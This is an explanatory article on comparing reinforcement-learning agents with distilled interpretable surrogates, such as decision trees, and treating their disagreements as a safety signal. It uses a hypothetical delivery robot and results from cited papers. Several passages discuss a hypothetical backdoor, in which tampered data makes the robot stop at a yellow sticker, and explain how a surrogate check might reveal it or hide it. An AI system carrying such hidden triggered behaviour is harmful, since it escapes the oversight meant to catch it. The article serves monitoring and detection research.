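# Disagreement between an agent and its interpretable surrogate as a safety signal

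## What a surrogate is and what its disagreements could mean

In machine learning, a surrogate is a simple model that people fit to the outputs of a complicated one so that they can read the simple model instead. The complicated model is often an agent, a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a program that steers a drone or switches lines in a power grid. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action. It is usually a neural network with too many numbers for anyone to read, whereas the surrogate might be a short list of if–then rules.

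The copy is never perfect, so in some situations the agent does one thing and the rules prescribe another. Researchers have mostly treated these disagreements as leftover error, but they may be useful. If the rules capture what the agent ordinarily does, the disagreements could show where it does something unusual, and whoever is responsible for its safety would want to look there. The disagreements could also occur because the rules are too crude.

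### A delivery robot and its copy

One example of an agent is a hypothetical robot that carries parcels along pavements. At each moment it uses its current state (a camera image, its speed, its battery charge, and its place on the map) to pick one of three actions: drive on, stop, or return to the depot. Its designers trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. A delivery earns 10 points, while a collision loses 100 and ends the trip.

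Rewards arrive late, so an agent has to choose actions by their expected future reward. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Suppose a pedestrian steps out some way ahead. If the robot stops, it will almost certainly deliver the parcel slightly late, so the Q-value is, say, 9.9. If it drives on, it has a 5% chance of a collision, and the Q-value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. The difference between the two Q-values, 5.4, is called the value gap. On an empty pavement, the gap between stopping for a moment and driving on might be 0.1.

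To build a surrogate, an engineer lets the robot run, records each state together with the action it chose, and fits a small decision tree to the records. Training one model to copy the outputs of another in this way goes by the name of distillation. Say the tree comes out with three questions:

1. Is anything within two metres ahead? If so, stop.
2. If not, is the robot at a crossing with a red light? If so, stop.
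3. If not, is the battery below 20%? If so, return to the depot. Otherwise, drive on.

When the path is clear for two metres, there is no red light and the battery is at 60%, the tree outputs "drive on". If the robot stops instead, this is a disagreement state. The tree's fidelity is how closely it matches the robot, over a stated set of states and by a stated measure. The fidelity gap is the behaviour the tree fails to reproduce. The audit states are the states used to fit the tree or to compare it with the robot.

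### Why people fit surrogates to agents

Some of the reasons for using a surrogate are practical. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) studies agents that reroute electricity to relieve overloaded lines. A wrong switch can set off cascading failures, operators may have to justify a switch afterwards, and a large neural network takes a lot of computation to run inside a real-time control loop. The paper's surrogate is a decision tree with 100 end points. Its first split tests which busbar one grid element is on, which an engineer can check and dispute.

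Another reason to build a surrogate is to have a policy whose properties can be proved. Testing alone cannot rule out rare failures, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), and proving a property of a neural network directly can take effort that grows exponentially with the network's size. Trees are far easier to reason about, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama distilled networks into trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). When they tried to verify one tree on a toy version of the video game Pong, they found a case in which it lost. They made the paddle slightly longer and proved that the tree then never loses.

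Surrogates are also used to explain what an agent is doing. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, distilled simulated search-and-rescue agents into decision trees and had a language model put the relevant path of questions into plain English. If every question on the path concerns unexplored rooms although rubble is in view, the agent is probably exploring. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, stress that an operator has to tell whether an agent is behaving correctly or is malfunctioning and needs intervention. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, list detecting misalignment as another use, in which someone reads the rules and finds the agent pursuing something its designers did not want.

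How much a proof about the tree is worth depends on whether the tree or the network is deployed. The proof by Bastani and colleagues covers only the tree, playing that one toy game with known physics and a paddle of a set length. It does not extend to the network or to other games. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, verified trees to show that the networks they were distilled from, which steered a simulated team of drones, were safe. Their trees matched the networks in 97.9% of held-out states. But a drone makes 200 decisions in an episode, and in the worst case a 2.1% mismatch at each of them adds 4.2 to the upper bound on the probability of a collision. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing. Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks for 10,000 simulated episodes and found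 collisions in 0.2% of them, against the 0.3% they had computed from the trees. This test is reassuring for the kind of starting positions they sampled, but it does not prove that the networks are safe.

### Why the mismatch usually ends up as one number

Papers on surrogates typically report fidelity as a single percentage. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, give a good reason to pay it little attention. They distilled game-playing agents into several kinds of surrogate. In a lunar-landing game, a tree matched one agent in 78.0% of states and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs for each action) matched it in 73.0%. But when the surrogates played in the agent's place, the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's score and the regression earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues concluded that the score matters most and that fidelity is a "secondary diagnostic".

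That makes sense for anyone who plans to hand control to the surrogate. But if the agent stays in control, the surrogate's score hardly matters, and the 22% of states in which the tree chose a different action are more interesting. These disagreements are probably also neglected for practical reasons. An average is easy to compute and compare across papers, whereas going through thousands of mismatched states is slow, the findings are hard to compare, and often nobody knows which action was right.

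Common states dominate the average, so it can hide large errors elsewhere. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and do not act. The surrogates had a mean squared error of 0.0536 over a whole neighbourhood of inputs, but 0.1094 in the small region right around the input each surrogate was built to explain. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that an agent's surrogate could similarly match it well on average but fail in rare, safety-critical cases.

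Farooq and Iqbal did look at where their mismatches fell. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred in crowded areas, with at least three other drones in communication range, and only 7% occurred within two grid cells of another drone. (To conclude that crowds attract disagreement, one would also need to know how much of their time the drones spend in crowds.)

### Four explanations of a disagreement

The robot stopped where the tree predicted it would drive on. At least four explanations fit. They have different implications for where else the robot and the tree should disagree, and for what should happen if the engineer refits the tree with the new states included or enlarges it by allowing more questions.

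**The state is novel.** Perhaps it is snowing, and neither the robot's training nor the records used to fit the tree included snow. Disagreements should then lie far from the audit states and become more frequent when the season or the neighbourhood changes. More questions will not help without new data. Refitting on snowy days will probably close the gap, but if the robot itself never trained on snow, its behaviour there is guesswork, and the refitted tree will copy it, so the danger will remain after the disagreement is gone. Not every unfamiliar state produces a mismatch. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) reports a surrogate that still matched its agent well in runs of a game outside its fitting data, although new runs of the same game are only mildly novel.

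**The decision is risky.** Perhaps a child is about to run across the path. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) sorts states into four categories. In a safe state every action carries a low risk, in a critical state only some do, in a dangerous state every action is too risky, and in an unsafe state the harm has already happened. Critical states are the ones where the choice between two actions can decide whether harm follows. The paper's example is a vehicle four metres from an obstacle. If it keeps its speed for one more step, braking afterwards comes too late.

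One reason to expect disagreements in such places is that critical moments are rare, so a fitting procedure that counts every mistake equally gains little by using one of three questions on them. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) gives the example of financial trading, where buying or not buying usually makes little difference but matters a great deal at the few moments when prices jump. A simple surrogate can copy only part of what the agent does, so it matters which part it copies. If risk is the explanation, the disagreements should occur where value gaps are large. Refitting with extra weight on those states should then remove the disagreements there, but a tree of fixed size will probably disagree more in states where little is at stake.

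**The agent has hidden behaviour.** Suppose someone tampered with the training data so that the robot stops whenever a small yellow sticker is in view. Behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present is called a backdoor, and that input is its trigger. The disagreements should then all involve the sticker but otherwise occur in ordinary conditions, such as good weather with no pedestrians. Refitting the tree on streets without stickers will not remove these disagreements, however large the tree is. If the audit states do include stickers, and the tree's questions can refer to them, a larger tree should gain a branch for stopping when a yellow sticker is present, and the engineer can find the backdoor by reading that branch. The engineer cannot tell from the tree whether anyone wanted that behaviour. That requires comparing the robot with a trusted policy, which is one that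 people have already judged acceptable, such as last year's software if it did not stop for stickers.

**The surrogate is too simple.** Suppose the robot stops whenever an object is closer than the distance it will cover in two seconds. That distance is three metres at 1.5 metres per second and one metre at 0.5 metres per second. The tree uses a fixed threshold of two metres. When an object is 2.5 metres away, the fast robot stops but the tree outputs "drive on". When an object is 1.5 metres away, the slow robot drives on but the tree outputs "stop". Nothing is wrong with the robot in either case. The disagreements occur in everyday states, on both sides of the robot's boundary between stopping and driving on. They should shrink steadily as the tree grows, because each added question about speed or distance lets the tree approximate that boundary more closely.

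Farooq and Iqbal's trees behaved this way, with fidelity rising from 91.2% to 98.3% as the maximum number of questions in a chain grew from 10 to 20. The inputs mattered even more. With up to 15 questions in a chain, trees reached 78.2% fidelity using the drones' raw readings alone and 97.9% when they could also use features such as distances, messages and task progress. A tree of any size would fail to learn the two-second rule if it had no access to speed.

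Larger trees are harder to read, and one with thousands of branches is hardly more readable than the network. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, pruned distilled trees with up to 1,024 end points, and in most tasks the reward fell sharply once pruning passed some point. A simple surrogate can also leave out something important. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict quantities and found that some surrogates closely matched a network's outputs but lacked its accuracy advantage over simpler models.

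The four explanations can hold at the same time. Snow, for example, is novel and makes braking risky, and a three-question tree cannot express it. Refitting or enlarging the surrogate is not a clean test of which explanations apply. Dmitruka and Freivalds tried both a single tree and a forest of 100 trees, and the forest matched the agent in 63.3% of test states, compared with 78.3% for the single tree. They suspect the records caused this. They had drawn three actions at random from the agent's probabilities for each state, so the same state could appear with conflicting actions, which the forest may have blended together. A disagreement also doesn't mean that the surrogate is wrong. In the same experiment, both surrogates kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, while the agent did so in 37.

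### The vocabulary of alarms

A safety check based on disagreement gives each state a disagreement score, which measures how strongly the agent and surrogate differ there, and flags the states with high scores. A flag on a state where nothing is wrong is a false alarm. Precision is the share of flagged states that are real problems. If the check flags 20 states and 8 are real problems, the other 12 are false alarms and the precision is 40%. Precision depends heavily on how rare problems are among all states.

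AUC does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen problem state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two problem states score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal states score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the problem state scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

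Two detectors with almost the same AUC can produce very different numbers of false alarms. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compares two ways of predicting a robot's failures from its network's internal activity, without a surrogate. The detector that used a small set of named features had an AUC of 0.991 and gave half as many false alarms as the one that used the full internal activity, which had an AUC of 0.988.

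## Building a surrogate whose disagreements can be interpreted

The engineer in the delivery-robot example fitted the tree once, to records of the robot's own trips. Most current methods use a loop:

1. Let the agent run, and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the agent chose there.
3. Fit the readable model to these pairs.
4. Let the model act in the agent's place, usually in simulation, and record the states it reaches.
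5. Label those states with the actions the agent would have chosen.
6. Add them to the earlier records, refit, and go back to step 4.

The choices made while building a surrogate affect where it disagrees with the agent, and some disagreements exist only because of those choices.

### Whose states to use

Write a\*(s) for the agent's action in state s and â(s) for the surrogate's. The simplest loss counts mismatches:

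L(s) = 1 if â(s) ≠ a\*(s), and 0 otherwise.

Behaviour cloning, which stops after step 3, minimises the average of this loss over the states the agent visits. A competent agent rarely gets into trouble, so its records contain few examples of how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a model to copy a planning program that plays Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The copy sometimes got stuck right against an obstacle, because no record covered that position, and more recordings of the planner did not help. In a kart-racing game, a model trained to copy a human driver kept falling off the track however many laps it was trained on, because the laps were all much alike.

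Ross and colleagues fix this with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which adds steps 4 to 6. It aims to minimise the same loss over the states that the surrogate reaches. In the kart game, each round added one lap of about 1,000 records, and after 15 rounds the copy never fell off the track.

In theory, this helps because it can limit how much the surrogate's mistakes compound. Suppose a run lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the surrogate errs in a fraction ε of the states the agent visits. Letting the surrogate act can then add up to T²ε to the total penalty, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes many more. If the surrogate errs in a fraction ε of the states it reaches itself, the added penalty is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 50, ε = 1% and u = 1,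 the two bounds are 25 and 0.5. If mistakes can't be corrected, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

These bounds concern a surrogate that takes control. When the agent stays in control and the surrogate is used only for comparison, the choice between cloning and DAgger is less clear. A cloned surrogate has no data on what the agent does after a gust of wind or a shove, so a disagreement there probably reflects missing data. DAgger removes many of these disagreements, but it also adds states that the agent would never reach on its own, where the agent may have had no training and its labels may be unreliable. A tree of fixed size has to fit those states too, so it may match the agent less well in the states the agent normally visits. It therefore makes sense to record which policy was in control when each state was reached and to count disagreements separately for the two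 groups.

DAgger also produces a list of disagreements as a by-product. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the labelling step as asking the expert, "Do I agree with the learner's action?" The answers are normally used right away in the next fit, but an engineer who keeps them can see which disagreements each refit removed.

The states can also be chosen in other ways. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project on balancing a pole, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) added random noise to the agent's actions while recording, so that the data included near-falls and recoveries. This needs no loop, but it only reaches states that a few random nudges can produce. Dmitruka and Freivalds kept only power-grid states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. Their tree could then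 use all of its 100 end points on stressed grids, but a disagreement on a calm grid would mean little, because the tree was never trained on one.

### Which mistakes count most

Counting all mismatches equally can favour the wrong surrogate. Bastani and colleagues give an example that amounts to a corridor with two prizes. The larger prize is behind a hatch near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The agent walks left and goes through the hatch. A surrogate that always walks left differs from the agent only at the hatch but earns nothing, while one that always walks right differs in nearly every state but earns almost as much as the agent. So a high rate of disagreement can mean just that the surrogate found another route to a similar result.

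Their algorithm, VIPER, starts from a loss that measures what a mismatch costs:

ℓ(s) = V(s) − Q(s, â(s)), where V(s) = Q(s, a\*(s)).

This is the value gap between the two actions. Averaged over the states the surrogate reaches and multiplied by the number of steps, it equals the total reward lost by putting the surrogate in control. Because the loss is hard to minimise directly, VIPER replaces it with an upper bound. Each state gets a weight equal to the cost of the worst available action,

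w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a.

In each round of the DAgger loop, VIPER draws states from the records with probability proportional to w(s) and fits an ordinary tree to the sample. In the Atari game Pong, the smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score of 21 had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for a tree fitted by DAgger with equal weights. For a score of 20, the node counts were 127 and 3,459.

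The weighting changes how a disagreement should be interpreted. If the delivery robot could only stop or drive on, the state with the pedestrian would have a weight of 5.4 and the empty pavement 0.1, so the pedestrian would appear 54 times as often in the sample. Nearly all of the tree's remaining disagreements would then be minor, such as brief stops on empty pavements. A serious disagreement that remains despite the weighting deserves more attention, because the procedure focuses mostly on removing such cases.

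One weakness of the weights is that they depend on the worst action, which the surrogate might never choose. Suppose the robot can also return to the depot, which loses it 4 points in either state. The weights are then 5.4 and 4, so the state with the pedestrian hardly stands out. In a task with many actions, some action is nearly always terrible, so the weights may barely distinguish critical states from ordinary ones.

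The Q-values also come from the agent's training. If someone tampered with the rewards so that stopping at a yellow sticker earns a high reward, VIPER will treat stopping there as important, and the tree will be more likely to copy it. If it does, the disagreement disappears, and the only trace of the backdoor is a branch in the tree. For agents without Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability the agent gives each action. An agent that picks among three actions with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% gets a weight of ln(98) ≈ 4.6 in that state, while probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% give about 0.3. This weight measures how strongly the agent prefers its action, which may not reflect how dangerous the state is.

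Harmful disagreements can also come from errors in the surrogate. In the toy Pong game, the case that Bastani and colleagues' tree lost began with the ball near the edge of the screen. The paddle oscillated and could miss the ball, a failure the original network did not have. They found that they could fix this by lengthening the paddle or by adding one question at the top of the tree that selected a safer action in that region.

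Dispoto and colleagues apply a similar idea to linear surrogates, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and turn the sums into probabilities. They use the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse an action is than what the agent would normally get. Their method raises

Σ π(a|s) A(s, a) − η Σ (π(a|s) − π\*(a|s))²

averaged over recorded states, where both sums run over actions, π and π\* are the surrogate's and the agent's action probabilities, and η sets how much plain matching counts. It uses a fixed set of the agent's trajectories and no DAgger loop. This is convenient when nobody can keep querying the agent, but it leaves the surrogate without data on other states.

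One of their tests shows how a mismatch can be meaningless. They gave a pendulum task 100 numbered actions and used a sine function to convert each number to a force, so several numbers produce practically the same push. Comparing action numbers would therefore count some practically identical pushes as disagreements. With between 3 and 10 recorded trajectories, adding the advantage term gave a higher and less variable average reward than matching alone. On a mountain-car task, where small errors matter little, matching alone was enough.

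The trading experiment shows the benefit of a very simple surrogate. The linear model reduced to one rule: buy if buy orders at the best price outnumber sell orders, and bet on a fall otherwise. A disagreement with that rule is easy to describe as the agent trading against the imbalance in the order book. This description doesn't show whether the agent had a good reason, and the method deliberately gives up detail where little money is at stake.

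### What the model can express

The form of the surrogate also affects the disagreements. An ordinary tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary, such as the robot's two-second rule, in steps. Al-Tamari and Kadour reduced this problem by adding an input that combined the pole's angle with its speed of rotation. But their agent could push with any force between −3 and 3, while a tree seven questions deep has at most 128 outputs. The two therefore differ slightly almost everywhere, and a check needs to ignore differences below some tolerance. The tree still kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes, though it switched the direction of its push rapidly. A single linear model cannot use an input differently in different regions, so it may be wrong across whole regions.

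Kohler and colleagues compared these forms by fitting about 40,000 surrogates with cloning, DAgger and a value-weighted version of DAgger. The surrogates were linear models, ordinary trees, trees whose tests combine inputs, and small neural networks. They then rewrote the surrogates as plain Python programs and used running time and length as rough measures of how hard each was to read. Cloning earned less reward than DAgger on the classic control and simulated-robot tasks, and value-weighted DAgger did best on the Atari games. No form was best on every task, as a small network gave the best trade-off between reward and readability in a lunar-landing game and a tree did in Pong. Some surrogates solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs and 18 actions. A surrogate that cannot play the game is of little use as a standard of comparison, because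 most of its disagreements with the agent probably reflect its own limits.

A surrogate can also be more complex in some parts of the state space than in others. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into regions, each with its own linear function. The method starts with one region and fits its function to 100 episodes of the agent's behaviour. It then finds states far from the region's centre where the critic, the agent's own network for estimating Q-values, gives the surrogate's action a low value. It groups these states into clusters, makes each cluster the centre of a new region, and refits. The comparison method places new regions at random. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

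| Task | Agent's reward | Reward, critic-placed | Regions | Reward, random | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal past a pit | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

On the first three tasks, using the critic reduces the number of regions more than it increases reward. On the walker, the random version used three times as many regions and still got less reward, so adding regions in the wrong places may not remove the disagreements that matter.

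The way Deproost and colleagues choose those places is flawed because they rank states by Q(s, â(s)) rather than by the gap V(s) − Q(s, â(s)). A state in which every action is bad therefore ranks as a problem even if the surrogate copies the agent perfectly, while a serious mistake in an otherwise promising state may go unnoticed. Ranking by the gap would target disagreements more directly.

A surrogate can closely match its agent while relying on different inputs. Dmitruka and Freivalds found that their agent relied mainly on how heavily lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. They warn that the tree's rules may generalise poorly when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions, so disagreements are likely there. The agent's design also affects how often the two disagree. Farooq and Iqbal distilled trees from drone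 teams that had similar success rates but sent different kinds of messages. The trees disagreed with the agents in 2.1% of states when the drones sent one of 128 fixed codes, and in 13.7% or 15.3% when they sent lists of continuous numbers. This difference in disagreement rates does not show a proportional difference in how strangely the teams behave.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the rules behind a decision in a deep VIPER tree can always be traced, but that a person could not work through the tree unaided. Trees can also be larger than they need to be, even for a task as simple as balancing a pole on a cart. Ringer and Tokic's pruning reduced the tree size for that task to six without losing performance. They had to check the reward after each round of cuts because some rarely used branches turned out to be crucial,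 and pruning by frequency alone would have created rare but serious disagreements.

### Refitting and enlarging the surrogate

One surrogate gives little indication of which disagreements come from its own limits. A practical test is to fit several and see which disagreements persist:

1. Set aside comparison states that stay out of every fit. Include some from unusual conditions.
2. Fit about ten surrogates of the same size, each with a new random seed and newly collected records.
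3. Do the same at two or three larger sizes, and preferably with a second form of model.
4. For each comparison state, count how many surrogates of each size differ from the agent.

The repeated fits matter because small changes in the data can change a tree a great deal. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that this instability makes any interpretation of the tree suspect. Its method has the original model label many more examples, until a refit would very probably produce the same splits. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) fits many trees to separately generated datasets and groups those that use the same input at each split. For a disagreement check, it is better to compare the trees' outputs, since trees with different splits can still prescribe the same actions. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making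 Tasks*, found policies that visited the same states and took the same actions while relying on different inputs. Groups of such policies also performed better under changed conditions than single policies did, which is another reason not to rely on one surrogate.

For the delivery robot, the counts might look like this, with ten trees of each size and no snow or stickers in the records used for fitting:

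| Comparison state | Trees that differ: 4 end points | 16 end points | 64 end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object 2.1 metres ahead, robot at 1 metre per second | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Object 2.5 metres ahead, robot at 1.5 metres per second | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Snow, clear path | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Yellow sticker, clear path | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first disagreement depends on where each tree's threshold happened to fall. The second disappears when the trees are large enough to include questions about speed, so it came from their limited size. In the snow, the trees also differ from one another, which suggests that the records do not determine what to do there. With the sticker, all 30 trees prescribe the same action but the robot does something else, so that is the state to investigate first.

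Persistent disagreement doesn't prove that the agent is the cause, because the surrogates share their inputs and the source of their records. If none of the trees had speed as an input, the second row would also read 10, 10, 10. The next step is to test one change at a time on the states where disagreement persists, first adding inputs and then adding similar states to the records. If a new input removes the disagreement, the engineer should check whether the agent has a legitimate reason to use it. If new records remove it, the tree's new branch may describe the unusual behaviour.

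Even a disagreement that disappears can reflect something about the agent. If the records had included a few stickers, the counts in the last row might have fallen just as they do in the second. The branches that removed a disagreement are therefore worth reading, particularly where the value gap was large.

Each surrogate size also needs repeated fits. Ringer and Tokic pruned a tree for a lunar lander with continuous controls. It earned 90% of the agent's reward with 1,024 end points, 62% with 126, and 78% with 32. Comparing only the last two would suggest that a larger tree is a worse copy. Farooq and Iqbal's trees improved more smoothly with size, but the gains shrank. Going from 15 to 20 questions in a chain increased the number of questions in each tree from about 1,800 to 4,200 but reduced disagreement by only 0.4 percentage points. The remaining 1.7% disagreement would be a sensible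 place to start looking, but an average cannot show whether the tree and agent disagree in the same states each time. Kohler and colleagues had enough surrogates to check this, but they compared them by reward and readability, not state by state.

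## Measuring how well the surrogate matches the agent

A fidelity figure is the expectation E[m(s)] with s drawn from d, where m(s) is the score for the difference between the agent and the surrogate in state s, and d is a distribution over states. The choice of d can affect the figure as much as the choice of m.

### The share of matching actions

The most common measure is the share of n states in which the two choose the same action:

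F = (1/n) Σ 1[â(s) = a\*(s)],

where the bracket counts as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It is easy to compute and needs no Q-values. But it treats a needless pause on an empty pavement like a failure to stop for a child, and common actions dominate it. If the delivery robot drives on in 95% of states, a "surrogate" that always outputs "drive on" scores 95%. Qian and colleagues ran into an extreme case. One of their agents took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states of the game Ms. Pac-Man, and another did so in all 278,159 states of Road Runner. Any surrogate can match such an agent perfectly, so they disregarded those results.

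One remedy is to compute the share separately for each action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) defines an action's activation rate as the percentage of times the agent took that action in which the surrogate's rule for it applied. A surrogate that never chooses to stop has a rate of 0% for stopping, even if the agent rarely stops. If a tree stops where the robot drives on, the error lowers the tree's rate for driving on.

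A high match rate can also come from the task, because two good models often agree even when neither is a copy of the other. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) imagine three independent classifiers that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%. They therefore recommend distilling a second surrogate in the same way from an independently trained model, as a control. For the delivery robot, this would mean training another robot from scratch, fitting a tree to it, and comparing that tree with the first robot. If both trees match the first robot about equally often, the match mostly reflects what any competent robot would do. A safety check is meant to find what is peculiar to this robot, so the control seems well worth the extra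 training run.

### Probabilities and continuous actions

Many agents pick actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The usual way to compare the agent's probabilities π\* with the surrogate's π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π\* ‖ π) = Σ π\*(a|s) ln[π\*(a|s) / π(a|s)],

summed over actions and averaged over states. It is zero only when the probabilities are identical. Suppose the robot stops with probability 60% and drives on with probability 40%. A surrogate with probabilities of 90% and 10% has the same most likely action and a divergence of 0.31. One with 45% and 55% has a different most likely action but a divergence of only 0.05. So the two measures rank these surrogates in opposite orders. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) reports a small reversal of this kind between two distilled language models. The model whose probabilities were closer to the original's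 agreed with it slightly less often on the most likely next token.

The order of the two policies in the formula matters. Forward KL, the order above, gives a large penalty when the surrogate assigns a low probability to something the agent often does. Reverse KL penalises the surrogate for doing things the agent rarely does. *Revisiting Distribution Matching for State-to-Vision Policy Distillation in Laparoscopic Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that training on forward KL tends to spread out a model's probabilities, while reverse KL tends to concentrate them and can understate uncertainty. Forward KL is probably the better choice for a safety check, because it picks up agent behaviour that is missing from the surrogate. However, it is infinite if a tree gives zero probability to an action the agent has any chance of taking. A common fix is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares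 each policy with the average of the two and is always finite.

When an agent chooses its actions at random, a crude surrogate can match it more often than a perfect copy would. A perfect copy of the 60/40 robot, choosing independently, would match it only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a surrogate that always stops would match it 60% of the time. To find out what a perfect copy would score, *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) records 200 actions of the original policy in each state, splits them into two halves, and measures the distance between the halves.

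When actions are continuous, such as forces, people usually report the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/n) Σ ‖a\*(s) − â(s)‖².

The squared error between the agent's and the surrogate's actions depends on the units of the action, so errors are not comparable across tasks without rescaling. It can also favour a surrogate that averages two safe actions into an unsafe one. If the agent passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the single action with the lowest squared error is to drive straight into the obstacle.

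A surrogate with a small error can also perform much worse than the agent. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) fitted several kinds of surrogate to agents in nine control tasks and measured both the error and the return, which is the total reward in a run. For a one-legged hopping robot, an ordinary tree had a lower error than a rule-based linear model (0.056 against 0.077), but it achieved only 17% of the agent's return, while the linear model achieved 85%. On a double pendulum, two surrogates had the same error of 0.012 but achieved 103% and 69% of the agent's return. They attribute such differences to small deviations that compound until the surrogate follows a different trajectory.

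### Value gaps and returns

The average value gap,

(1/n) Σ [V(s) − Q(s, â(s))],

measures what the mismatches cost. Over the states that the surrogate reaches by itself, it is the loss that VIPER starts from. Over the states that the agent visits, it gives the cost of letting the surrogate make one decision before the agent takes over again.

The Q-values may be wrong, especially in states the agent rarely visited in training. Disagreements that lose little value also nearly vanish from the average. If a backdoor makes the robot stop briefly at yellow stickers, and each stop loses 0.1 points, the value gap will look harmless. The measure is good for finding risky decisions but may miss hidden behaviour.

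*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares whole value functions. It estimates the reward each policy would earn from every state, then calculates the normalised root-mean-square difference between the two sets of estimates. This measure includes the consequences of later actions, but it requires dividing the whole state space into a grid. For larger tasks, the paper uses the share of matching actions instead.

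The ratio of returns, G(surrogate)/G(agent), is simpler still, since it requires only running each policy many times and dividing the average totals. It includes the effect of compounding errors but doesn't show where the policies differ, and policies that behave differently can earn the same reward. The ratio is also hard to interpret when returns are close to zero or negative. If the agent earns −200 and the surrogate −400, the ratio is 200%, which looks like an improvement. One of Qian and colleagues' linear surrogates scored −1,471% in the lunar-landing game.

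A close match in behaviour does guarantee a similar return if the match covers everything the two policies do. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses the inequality

V(agent) − V(surrogate) ≤ 2R D / (1 − γ),

where R is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount applied to each later step, and D is the total variation distance between how often the two policies visit each pair of state and action. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and D = 1%, the surrogate can fall short by at most 2 points, on a scale where the maximum return is 100. The inequality does not work in reverse, since equal returns leave D unrestricted.

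### Two surrogates that both score 95%

Suppose an engineer compares two trees with the delivery robot in 10,000 states. The robot drives on in 9,000 of them and stops in 1,000, and 500 of those stops are for a pedestrian who has stepped out ahead. Tree A makes 500 mistakes, all brief, scattered stops on empty pavements, where the value gap is 0.1. Tree B also makes 500 mistakes, but it drives on in all 500 states with a pedestrian ahead, where the value gap is 5.4.

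| Measure | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching actions, all states | 95% | 95% |
| Matching actions where the robot stops | 100% | 50% |
| Matching actions where the robot drives on | 94.4% | 100% |
| Average value gap | 0.005 | 0.27 |
| Matching actions if half of all states had a pedestrian | 97.4% | 50% |

If the trees controlled the robot, tree A would be slow and tree B would be dangerous. Even if the robot stays in control and the tree is used only for comparison, tree B is a bad standard, because it disagrees with the robot whenever the robot correctly stops for a pedestrian and would agree with it if it failed to stop. The headline figure of 95% does not reflect these problems.

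### Which states to average over

The last row of the table uses the same trees and measure as the first, but a different mix of states. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) distinguishes three versions of fidelity, according to whether the states come from the agent's runs, the surrogate's runs, or a selection that someone finds interesting.

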